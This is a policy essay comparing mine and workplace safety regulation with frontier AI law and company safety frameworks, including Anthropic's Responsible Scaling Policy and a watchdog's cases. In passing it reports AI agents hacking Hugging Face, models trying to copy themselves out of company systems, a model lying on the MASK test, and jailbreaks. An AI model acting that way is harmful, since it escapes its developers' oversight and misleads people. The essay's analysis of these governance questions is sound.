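The required examination book had become mere paperwork, but Massey's managers knew about hazards and concealed them. Complying with detailed rules had not distracted them from the danger. Massey also broke specific rules about ventilation, rock dust and equipment, and obeying those rules would very probably have prevented the explosion. A safety case regime might not have helped, because the same managers would have written the safety case.

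The case reflects worse on enforcement. MSHA issued 515 citations and orders at the mine in 2009 but did not get Massey to run it safely, and the agency later found in its own review that it had failed to use some of its strongest powers. Massey could afford the fines and contested many of them. Its former chief executive, Don Blankenship, served a year in prison for conspiring to violate safety standards.

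### The silica rule and recent enforcement

MSHA reduced the dust limit to 1.5 milligrams per cubic metre in 2016. In April 2024 it issued a separate limit for silica of 50 micrograms per cubic metre, about half of what the old rules effectively allowed. Coal mines were supposed to comply from April 2025, but that month a federal appeals court put the rule on hold and MSHA postponed enforcement.

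In July 2025 the agency proposed to stop its district managers from adding requirements to individual mines' roof and ventilation plans. The government presented the proposal as deregulation, but it would also reduce the role of expert judgment. A district manager who knew that a particular mine had weak shale above the seam could not insist on longer roof bolts unless a general rule required them.

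Enforcement eased slightly in fiscal year 2025, according to the latest official figures. Across all types of mine, MSHA issued 87,372 citations and orders, 7% fewer than the year before, and proposed penalties fell from $71.1 million to $62.4 million. Inspectors spent about as many hours at each mine as before. Deaths fell from 31 to 28, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Any effect on black lung will take many years to appear.

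### Trenches, needles and machines

Studies of narrower rules are easier to interpret because researchers can compare the injuries a rule was meant to prevent with other injuries in the same industry.

Since 1989 OSHA's revised excavation standard has required builders to slope, shore or shield the walls of nearly any trench at least five feet deep. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that favours regulation, credits the rule with a 40% lower death rate from cave-ins. Anthony Suruda and colleagues found in 2002 that the rate had roughly halved, and that deaths from other causes in construction had fallen significantly less. OSHA had also been inspecting more trenches since 1985, so the study measures the combined effect of the rule and its enforcement. Enforcement still matters. Trench deaths rose to 39 in 2022, when OSHA announced a crackdown in July, and fell to 15 in 2023 under the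 same rule.

A law passed in 2000 required American hospitals to use safer needles, such as those with a shield that covers the point after use, and to consult front-line staff about which to buy. Elayne Phillips and colleagues examined almost 24,000 injuries from needles and other sharp objects at 85 hospitals between 1995 and 2005. The injury rate dropped by about 38% in 2001, when the law took effect, and stayed well below its earlier level. As with roof bolts, the safer equipment already existed, but many employers had not bought it.

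OSHA's lockout rule of 1989 is a less encouraging case. It requires workers to shut off and lock a machine's power supply before repairing it, so that nobody can restart it during the repair. Public Citizen credits the rule with preventing 120 deaths and 50,000 injuries a year. But in 2007, Maria Bulzacchelli and colleagues compared the deaths the rule was meant to prevent with other deaths in manufacturing and found no detectable effect. Such deaths are rare enough that the study could have missed a modest benefit, and it did not cover injuries. The rule also depends more on people's behavior than a needle shield does. Workers have to follow the procedure every time, often alone and under pressure to restart production, and inspectors are seldom there to check.

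In 2016, Emile Tompa and colleagues reviewed research on safety enforcement from several countries. They found strong evidence that inspections leading to penalties reduce injuries, and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect. This need not conflict with the mining studies in which higher fines had no effect, because whether a violation has any consequence may matter more than the size of the fine. Inspectors who impose a penalty usually also order the employer to fix the violation, so some of the benefit that the reviewed studies attribute to penalties probably comes from the repair.

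## What the law requires of frontier AI developers, and in how much detail

The American coal mining law of 1969 set limits on methane and dust that an inspector could check with a meter. No law in Europe or the United States sets a comparable limit for a frontier AI model. The law that now binds frontier developers is mainly management-based, meaning that it requires them to write down how they will find and control severe risks, publish at least part of this, and do what they wrote. The prescriptive parts mostly cover who has to comply, what goes into a report and when it is due.

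### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Since August 2025 the EU AI Act has required companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", evaluate their models, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a reference for staff at AI companies, these duties apply to any company that has deployed a model in the EU that took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver.

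The details are in a Code of Practice that companies can choose to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed its chapter on safety and security, but Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies with the law in some other adequate way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and may get more requests for information. The Code works rather like the English guidance on fire safety in buildings, which builders don't have to follow if they can justify an alternative.

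Signatories must write a safety framework before they put a model on the market. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the framework should sort models into risk tiers by their measurable capabilities, with at least one tier that no current model has reached. Each company decides where its tiers begin. One company might start a tier at models that can find flaws in office software, and another at models that can break into a power company unaided.

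The Code is firmer on outside evaluation and security. Signatories must have qualified outside evaluators test each new model, unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. They must also protect their models against outside attackers other than states and against insiders, including any model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, get access to models, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Enforcement has been mild so far. The Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as its preferred first step. Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security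 requests* reports that it then sent AI companies formal questions about security, without finding that any of them had broken the law.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10^26 operations, and imposes stricter duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework on catastrophic risks, which include help with biological or nuclear weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control. The law lists the topics the framework must cover, such as risk assessment and the security of the trained model, but the company chooses the tests, thresholds and safeguards.

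A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but also gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises to test its most advanced model every four weeks, and another promises to test "as appropriate". If both go six weeks without a test, only the first has clearly broken the law, although they have been equally careless. The maximum fine per violation is also small, at 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. In Europe, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

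New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers to "describe in detail" how they test for dangerous capabilities, and to report incidents faster than California requires. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the text close to California's. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

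| Duty | Where it applies | Form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | California, New York | Management-based rule |
| Write and follow a safety framework with tiers of risk | EU Code | Management-based rule |
| Mitigate systemic risks | EU AI Act | General duty |
| Protect models against insiders and non-state attackers | EU Code | Outcome standard |
| Have outside evaluators test each new model | EU Code | Prescriptive rule, with an exception |
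| Send the state a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months | California | Prescriptive rule about reporting |
| Report serious incidents by a deadline | All | Prescriptive rule |

### Where the law is specific

The most specific duties are about reporting.

| Event | Who must report it | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Developers under California law | 24 hours |
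| Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | EU Code signatories | 2 days |
| Safety incident | Developers under New York law, from 2027 | 72 hours |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | EU Code signatories | 5 days |
| Death of a person | EU Code signatories | 10 days |
| Other critical safety incidents | Developers under California law | 15 days |

Signatories to the Code must also update the AI Office "at least every four weeks" until they resolve an incident, explain its root cause in a final report within 60 days of resolving it, and keep the records for five years. The Code is much less specific about safeguards. Security measures must be "appropriate", and outside evaluators must have "adequate" access, computing power and time. The Code recommends giving evaluators "at least twenty business days" but does not require it.

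A developer could meet all these deadlines and still release a dangerous model. But meeting them takes little staff time and gives regulators information they would otherwise have to get from the news. If AI law does turn safety work into paperwork, the frameworks are more likely to be the cause, because they take far more staff time and their quality is much harder to judge.

The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations are precise too, but they only determine which developers the laws cover. Anyone with the training records can check whether a model exceeds them. The thresholds are also crude, because a developer that learns to build an equally capable model with fewer operations may fall below them.

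China's rules are more detailed. Zhang and colleagues describe a recommended national standard from April 2025 that has technical specifications for 31 kinds of risk, with numerical thresholds for tests before release. Most of China's rules concern matters such as content, discrimination and ordinary security rather than catastrophes. This may be why they can be so exact, since a tester can count how often a model gives a forbidden answer, but there is no agreed way to measure how close a model is to escaping control.

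### Federal approval under unpublished rules

Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models, but in 2026 the federal government began to influence which ones companies could release. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" letting officials examine leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing". Just Security pointed out on 8 June that the administration could not lawfully impose licensing without a new law or some existing statutory power. On 12 June the Commerce Department used such a power, applying export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, and the company had to withdraw them from the public until 1 July.

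On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. The administration cleared a wider launch in July. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls this a de facto licensing system. Conner works for the Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes much of what the administration does, and makes the fuller argument in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that a company that has just watched officials remove a rival's models is unlikely to treat the next request as optional.

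The framework followed a White House meeting with the largest companies in early August, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The government has not published the framework, so outsiders cannot tell which models it covers, or whether officials apply a fixed test or their own judgment. It therefore can't be placed among the four forms of requirement.

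The Center for American Progress warns that an administration could use unpublished standards to hold back a critic's model and approve a friend's. Written, published criteria would make such favoritism easier to detect and to challenge in court, a benefit separate from any effect on how carefully engineers work.

On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a separate voluntary accord with Trump. They promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to review the results. Duball found no mechanism for enforcing the accord (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Its text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law eventually (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

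The companies have since accepted deadlines, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company writes the standards and hires the auditor who checks them.

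### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three pending bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. An approval requirement settles who decides and when, but not what the developer has to show. MONITOR could produce a queue like the one at England's Building Safety Regulator unless the new regulator publishes criteria that ordinary staff can apply.

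The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards. The government could also make a company "specify ... and adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", which is a management-based rule if the company proposes the bounds. It could require the company to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which could become prescriptive. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, so the bill also contains something like a general duty.

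Putting evaluators inside companies would reduce the problem behind the coal dust fraud, which was that companies took their own measurements. It would not eliminate it, because evaluators who depend on a company's engineers for access and explanations can come to see things their way. Another weakness of the draft is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although officials could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

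### Principles first and rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that the law should start with broad requirements and become more rule-based as good practice becomes clearer. It recommends that governments first require developers to follow high-level principles, such as keeping risks "to an acceptable level", and have regulators and independent third parties closely monitor how they do it. Governments should also urgently build up the regulators' expertise. Some duties could be specific from the start, such as what developers report about their models.

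Their example of misuse shows why they wanted to wait. Developers had mostly taught models to refuse harmful requests by training them on human ratings of their answers. Newer research suggested that changing how a model internally represents harmful content might work better. If a law had prescribed the older method in 2023, it could have tied companies to the weaker one.

So far the law has followed the first recommendation more closely than the other two. California and New York let companies choose their own safeguards but don't require regular outside audits, and the accord's audits are voluntary. Schuett and colleagues recommended combining flexibility with other measures. They also thought developers might have to submit a safety case before each release, and that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices, which is close to what the SAFE AI Act proposes.

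They based their advice on seven assumptions and accepted that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if these were wrong. The assumption that risks are poorly understood and change quickly has held up well. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos had powerful hacking abilities, and by June those abilities had changed federal policy. The assumption that many safety practices are still new is less true than it was. European and American law now share a core of capability tests, written thresholds and incident reports. The law could set out these requirements in more detail, but not how the tests themselves are done.

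Schuett and colleagues also assumed that regulators lack expertise and information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Yet Schuett and colleagues expected regulators to find it easier to judge companies' practices than to write detailed rules. Any one judgment is probably easier, but regulators would need experts again for every new model, so over several years judging practices may take more expertise than writing detailed rules.

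Another assumption was that a few rich companies could cope with legal uncertainty. The largest have coped so far, though Axios' *AI+ Government* reported in June that Washington's case-by-case interventions were causing "major uncertainty". Much of that uncertainty came from officials acting without published standards, which is worse than having to interpret a broad principle.

### Who invents safeguards, and who adopts them

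The main support for flexible law is the assumption that developers are best placed to innovate on safety. They employ many of the leading researchers, pay them well and can give them unrestricted access to models. Schuett and colleagues argue that a broad principle encourages companies to look for better methods, which they have no reason to do when a rule prescribes the method.

Developers probably still have this advantage in 2026. But inventing a safeguard is different from adopting one that costs money. Roof bolts and shielded needles existed before the law pushed mines and hospitals to use them properly. A government could leave the inventing to AI companies and still require all of them to adopt a method once it has clearly worked at one.

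An outcome standard would also leave companies free to invent their own methods. Schuett and colleagues suggest a set level of robustness against "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. A regulator could hire skilled testers, give them a fixed number of hours and fail the model if they succeeded in jailbreaking it. But a company that knew the test could train its model to resist only those particular attacks.

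The other assumption about developers is that their incentives differ from the public's, because competition pushes them to spend too little on safety. There is now more evidence for this. Duball relays a New York Times report that OpenAI staff's security concerns went unheeded for months before the company's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for the whole industry to slow down, which suggests that the market does not reward enough caution.

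Schuett and colleagues were unsure what follows from this. A company with the wrong incentives may interpret a principle to suit itself, but it may equally treat a detailed rule as a box to tick. Whether outsiders can check compliance seems to matter more than how detailed the requirement is. A company can cut corners more easily under a framework it wrote and assesses itself than under a requirement, broad or narrow, that someone else tests.

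### What developers object to

Developers' main public argument against prescriptive rules is that AI changes too quickly for them. When Anthropic proposed a transparency law in July 2025, it argued that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because methods of evaluating models go out of date within months. AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, likewise defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

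Other objections have less to do with detail. When Meta refused to sign the EU Code, its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, complained that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Employers' lawyers make the first complaint about vague workplace standards, and more precise wording would answer it. OpenAI said of the limited launch of GPT-5.6 that government access of this kind should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI was objecting to officials deciding on releases, whatever standard they use. Developers also disagree with each other. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* notes that Anthropic itself had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, though not in the arbitrary way it did in June.

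Critics reply that flexible duties let companies judge their own compliance. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other groups wrote to Senate leaders. They asked Congress to give the government, "not AI companies", the power to set binding safety standards, and to require independent audits of models. They argued that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether companies are keeping even their own commitments.

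This reply is strong against the September accord, under which a company can quietly miss a deadline without legal consequence. It is weaker against SB 53, which lets the state fine a company for breaking its framework, and against the EU Code, which requires outside evaluation. But under both, the company still decides most of what it will be judged on.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The letter is about who should set the standards, and a government that set them could still specify outcomes and leave the methods to developers. Anthropic's point about speed applies most to tests written into a statute, which only the legislature can change. An agency could replace an outdated test within weeks if the law allowed it, but it would need staff who knew the field well enough to notice that the test had stopped working.

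## What written safety rules have done inside AI companies so far

Anthropic has already had to replace safety tests in its Responsible Scaling Policy because they stopped working. The company wrote the policy itself, adopted it in September 2023, when no law required one, and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The policy is the best-documented case of written safety rules at work inside a frontier AI developer, because Anthropic publishes each version and its employees argue about the changes in public. It is only indirect evidence about regulation, because no official could fine Anthropic for breaking the policy and the company could rewrite any rule it disliked.

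### If-then rules and the 2026 rewrite

Anthropic (2026) explains that the original policy relied on if-then commitments. If a model passed a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to apply a stricter set of safeguards. If it could not do so in time, it was supposed to pause. Anthropic called each set an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for example, required stronger defences against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

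The first version also contained some prescriptive rules about testing. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists where it did not follow those rules to the letter in the first year.

| Rule in the first policy | What happened | Rule from October 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluate models every three months | One round finished three days late, and teams used the time to improve their tests | Evaluate after six months of improvements, or a fourfold rise in effective computing power |
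| Test autonomy with named placeholder tasks | Teams used other tasks that they considered better | Argue that the model is well short of the threshold, with no fixed tests |
| Show a sixfold margin before the threshold | Teams had not designed the tests in one area to measure the margin | Give an informal estimate |

Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the three-month rule forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough ones and better methods. This is a clear example of a prescriptive rule crowding out better safety work at an AI company, although it relies on the company's own account. However, a more detailed checklist might have prevented another lapse, in which some evaluations left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as getting it to reason step by step.

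On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. It had found the policy's thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped, and it doubted that any company could meet the higher levels alone.

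The new version drops the implied promise to pause. The most demanding safeguards are now recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own. It does promise to keep its ASL-3 protections, publish a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of non-binding goals, and issue a Risk Report every three to six months. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new version did not weaken any safeguard already in place, but the policy still became close to a pure management-based rule.

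### What the old policy did, according to Holden Karnofsky

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. He has published a first-hand account of the old policy, and parts of that account match what critics of detailed rules would predict.

The most serious problem Karnofsky describes is pressure on the company's risk assessments. People understood the next thresholds to require protection against state-backed hackers, which he thought impossible in the time available unless Anthropic slowed down drastically, perhaps for years. Finding that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have greatly damaged the company. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He does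 not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments as a result. But subjective assessments are the easiest for such pressure to influence, and two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it had needed more of them than it would like to rule out one of its research thresholds for a new model.

Security was a milder problem. Work on ASL-3 concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave the company's computers. Because a large model's weights are a huge file, these limits slow down theft. Karnofsky considers this focus a reasonable bet, but worries that it led the company to neglect many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

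He also warns that these policies can divert safety staff from their most important work, because they often do the compliance work too. People who find a requirement unreasonable may also put great effort into satisfying its wording rather than its purpose. He presents both as risks and gives no figures for staff or hours, so they are weaker evidence than the problems he saw himself.

In the same account, Karnofsky says he believes that Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, for certain dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, are stronger than they would have been without something like the policy. Largely because of the policy, researchers gave priority to classifiers, which screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Many departments then had to cooperate to make them work. Engineers had to build them into products cheaply, other staff had to deal with customers whose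 harmless requests were blocked, and partners selling access to the models had to run the same checks. Busy people helped because the goal was published and had the leadership's backing. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

Writing things down helped too. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, staff wrote a report explaining to the board and the public why the safeguards were good enough. Karnofsky found that gathering the information in one place helped them see their biggest weaknesses. Later, when someone proposed an exemption or a change, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update. In the multitask model's terms, documentation and analysis were complements here.

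Detailed wording explains little of the harm Karnofsky describes, since the thresholds that put pressure on risk assessments were among the vaguest parts of the policy. The pressure came from tying a severe penalty to the company's own findings. Mine operators faced similar pressure when they sampled the dust in their own mines.

The security standard was also unclear. Employees disagreed about whether it covered sophisticated colleagues with authorised access to the weights. On 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended the policy to exclude such insiders. It argued that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this. That may be right, but a company under a legal standard could not have settled the question by amending the standard itself.

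### What critics say about the account and the rewrite

Karnofsky is an interested party because he wanted to loosen the rules he describes, which bound his employer. Some of what he reports embarrasses Anthropic, which makes it more believable. Even so, his observations deserve more weight than his conclusion that looser rules will work better. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes another employee, Drake Thomas, who agrees that the original approach misdirected effort and distorted incentives. Thomas also supports the rewrite, so his agreement is only partial corroboration.

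Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it needed to break the old rules, but argues that the company broke promises people had relied on. Oliver Habryka, a critic Mowshowitz quotes, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Thomas concedes that he and others made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were.

Karnofsky and Mowshowitz disagree about what made the old policy work. Karnofsky thinks it worked mostly because everyone knew that the leadership supported a public goal, and he expects the prospect of embarrassment to keep motivating people. Mowshowitz worries that a company with no duty to stop will invest too little in precautions. On this view, public anger at broken commitments enforced the old policy, and aspirations do little to constrain a company that has changed its mind.

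Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, disliked Anthropic's rewrite of its policy at first but became more positive. They agree that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. They had also doubted that the company would ever pause, and would rather it be honest about that than make a commitment it would not keep. But they object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that the new policy requires independent review only in narrow circumstances.

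Anthropic's policy provides for a third party to check about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. The company specifies that this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The auditors who praised the Nimrod team's training records and hazard database did a similar kind of review.

### Crossing the threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic has redefined its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research several times. Under the July 2026 version, models cross it if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They also cross it if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research, and the trend looks likely to accelerate further.

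Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years' progress in one. If models normally gain as much each year as they would from nine times more computing power, the doubled rate is equivalent to 81 times more computing power a year (9 × 9), not 18. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR (2026) used the company's internal data to estimate that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review that month, it concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. On 10 November Anthropic stated in its amended S-1, the document a company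 files with American regulators before selling shares to the public, that it had met its threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones.

Anthropic published the August report under the new policy, when finding a high level of acceleration no longer implied a pause. If METR's review is right, removing that consequence was not enough to make the company's reports accurate, which supports critics of the rewrite. But Anthropic may have made an honest mistake about something that was changing month by month, and nobody knows what it would have reported under the old rules.

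Defenders can reply that the company declared in the S-1 that it had crossed a major threshold, and Karnofsky thought the old policy discouraged such declarations. Yet METR had published its estimate five days before the filing, and misleading investors in an S-1 is illegal. Declaring the threshold crossed also had much lighter consequences than it would have had under the old policy. The new policy mostly calls for work that Anthropic had already planned, plus outside review if it heavily redacts a risk report. It requires a delay only in limited cases, such as when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Outsiders cannot easily check METR's estimate or the company's judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up.

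### Other developers and their frameworks

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks whether AI companies follow their published frameworks. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes three cases from the group's work.

| Model | What the framework said | What the company did | Its explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | A "High" rating for cybersecurity triggers safeguards against misaligned behavior | Released the model while acknowledging that its measures might not appear to meet the standard | The wording was ambiguous, and the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods |
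| Google's updated Deep Think, February 2026 | Evaluate again after a "material increase in performance" | Relied on evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro, although the score on one reasoning test had risen from 31.1% to 84.6% | Deep Think ran on the older model, and additional tests had confirmed that it was safe to launch |
| xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | Do not deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK | Released a model that scored 71.9%, a week after publishing the rule | The model was for coding, so the limit did not apply |

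OpenAI's explanation is weak because it depends on the model lacking an ability the company says it has no robust way to test. Google's explanation became harder to accept a week later, when the company released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers from this release that Deep Think had been running on a new model all along.

In all three cases the complaint is that a company did less than its framework required, not that complying with the framework displaced better work. xAI's rule was the most precise and its breach was the clearest, with a score of 71.9% against a limit of 50%, while OpenAI and Google could dispute what their wording meant. The precise limit did not stop xAI because nobody was in a position to enforce it. A later xAI model scored 49%, which is consistent with gaming, as were the ambulance response times just inside eight minutes, but one score cannot prove it.

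California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow their frameworks since January 2026. If OpenAI's critics have read its framework correctly, the release of GPT-5.3-Codex could have broken the law as well as the framework. The same applies to Deep Think. The companies would probably defend themselves with the explanations in the table. xAI's release came before the law took effect.

The law may also have encouraged weaker promises. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards for them. Anthropic says it wants to keep the voluntary policy focused on its most important measures and handle legal duties elsewhere. That separation is reasonable, but it also means the company can drop its more demanding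 promises without breaking the law.

### Symbolic compliance and gradual drift

More systematic evidence comes from companies' work on AI ethics, including fairness, privacy and transparency. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of the people who do this work. In more than 120 of them, companies gave ethics work lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners in several studies feared their work was becoming a "check-the-box" exercise, and mainly blamed shortages of time, money and staff. In finance, human resources and health care, some organisations had made fairness testing a formal requirement without assigning anyone who knew how to do it.

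Deng and colleagues warn that AI companies may be building the kind of symbolic structures that Edelman found in civil rights law. But they found that regulation helps too, because practitioners cite existing and expected laws to win money and staff from reluctant managers, much as safety managers used OSHA's rules to persuade their colleagues. Deng and colleagues therefore want requirements that match the actual stages of building an AI system and make companies justify their trade-offs and act on the risks they find.

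Few of the studies in the review covered frontier developers, so it says little about them, and five of its nine authors work at Microsoft. It describes ethics teams as badly understaffed, while companies assign engineers to building models first. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that compliance departments are using up the engineering budget. To test the idea properly, researchers would need counts of compliance staff and safety researchers from before and after a rule took effect, which neither interviews nor Karnofsky provides.

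Safety work can also weaken while everyone follows the procedures. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster, which killed seven astronauts. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights, but each safe return made the erosion look more acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies face the same danger, because every model released without a disaster makes the next release easier to approve.

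Barkett and colleagues concede that their evidence of drift, which includes companies' revisions of their safety policies, also fits honest learning. To distinguish the two, they propose checking whether the revisions follow new information about safety, which would suggest learning, or moves by competitors, which would suggest drift.

Anthropic's policy gives a mixed result on this test. The company dropped the three-month interval because it had led to worse evaluations, which looks like learning. The changes to its escape clause look more like drift. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency". The next version allowed this whenever a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and the 2026 rewrite cites competition as a main reason for dropping the pause. But the rewrite also extended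 risk reporting to some models that Anthropic uses only internally, which is not what one would expect from drift. A proper test would need to cover revisions by many companies.

### Safety cases and audits for AI

Anthropic now recommends that developers of the most capable models make a "strong argument" that they are safe, which is close to asking for a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that most proposed safety cases for frontier AI start too late in development. Typically, the developer argues that it tested the finished model and found nothing too dangerous. An aircraft engineer would instead argue from decisions made throughout the design, and the final tests would be only part of the evidence. An AI developer could do the same by explaining, for example, how it changed a model's training to limit the model's knowledge of weapons.

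Feakins and colleagues warn that without this earlier work, AI safety cases could become "paper safety", documents that rubber-stamp a decision, as the Nimrod's did. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risks as the system develops. They work in safety assurance and naturally think well of its methods, but the Nimrod safety case supports their point about timing, because engineers wrote it after the aircraft had already flown for 30 years.

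Anthropic's Risk Reports are meant to avoid one of these faults. Karnofsky explains that a safety case starts from the premise that the company has met a standard, whereas a Risk Report describes the level of risk, whatever it is. Haddon-Cave similarly proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases". If METR's review of the August report is right, changing the premise does not guarantee an accurate assessment.

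*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors examine the whole company and not only its models. They would see confidential records, interview staff, look at how managers make safety decisions, and choose their own criteria instead of using the company's. The aim is to avoid the narrow focus on documents that weakens many workplace safety audits.

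The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception, but nobody yet knows how to do this. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditing could itself become a "checkbox exercise", and they want a separate body to oversee the auditors. They also say that the number of auditors must grow quickly without a loss of quality. Several members of the group work for organisations that already evaluate AI models or might carry out such audits, so they have a stake in the proposal.

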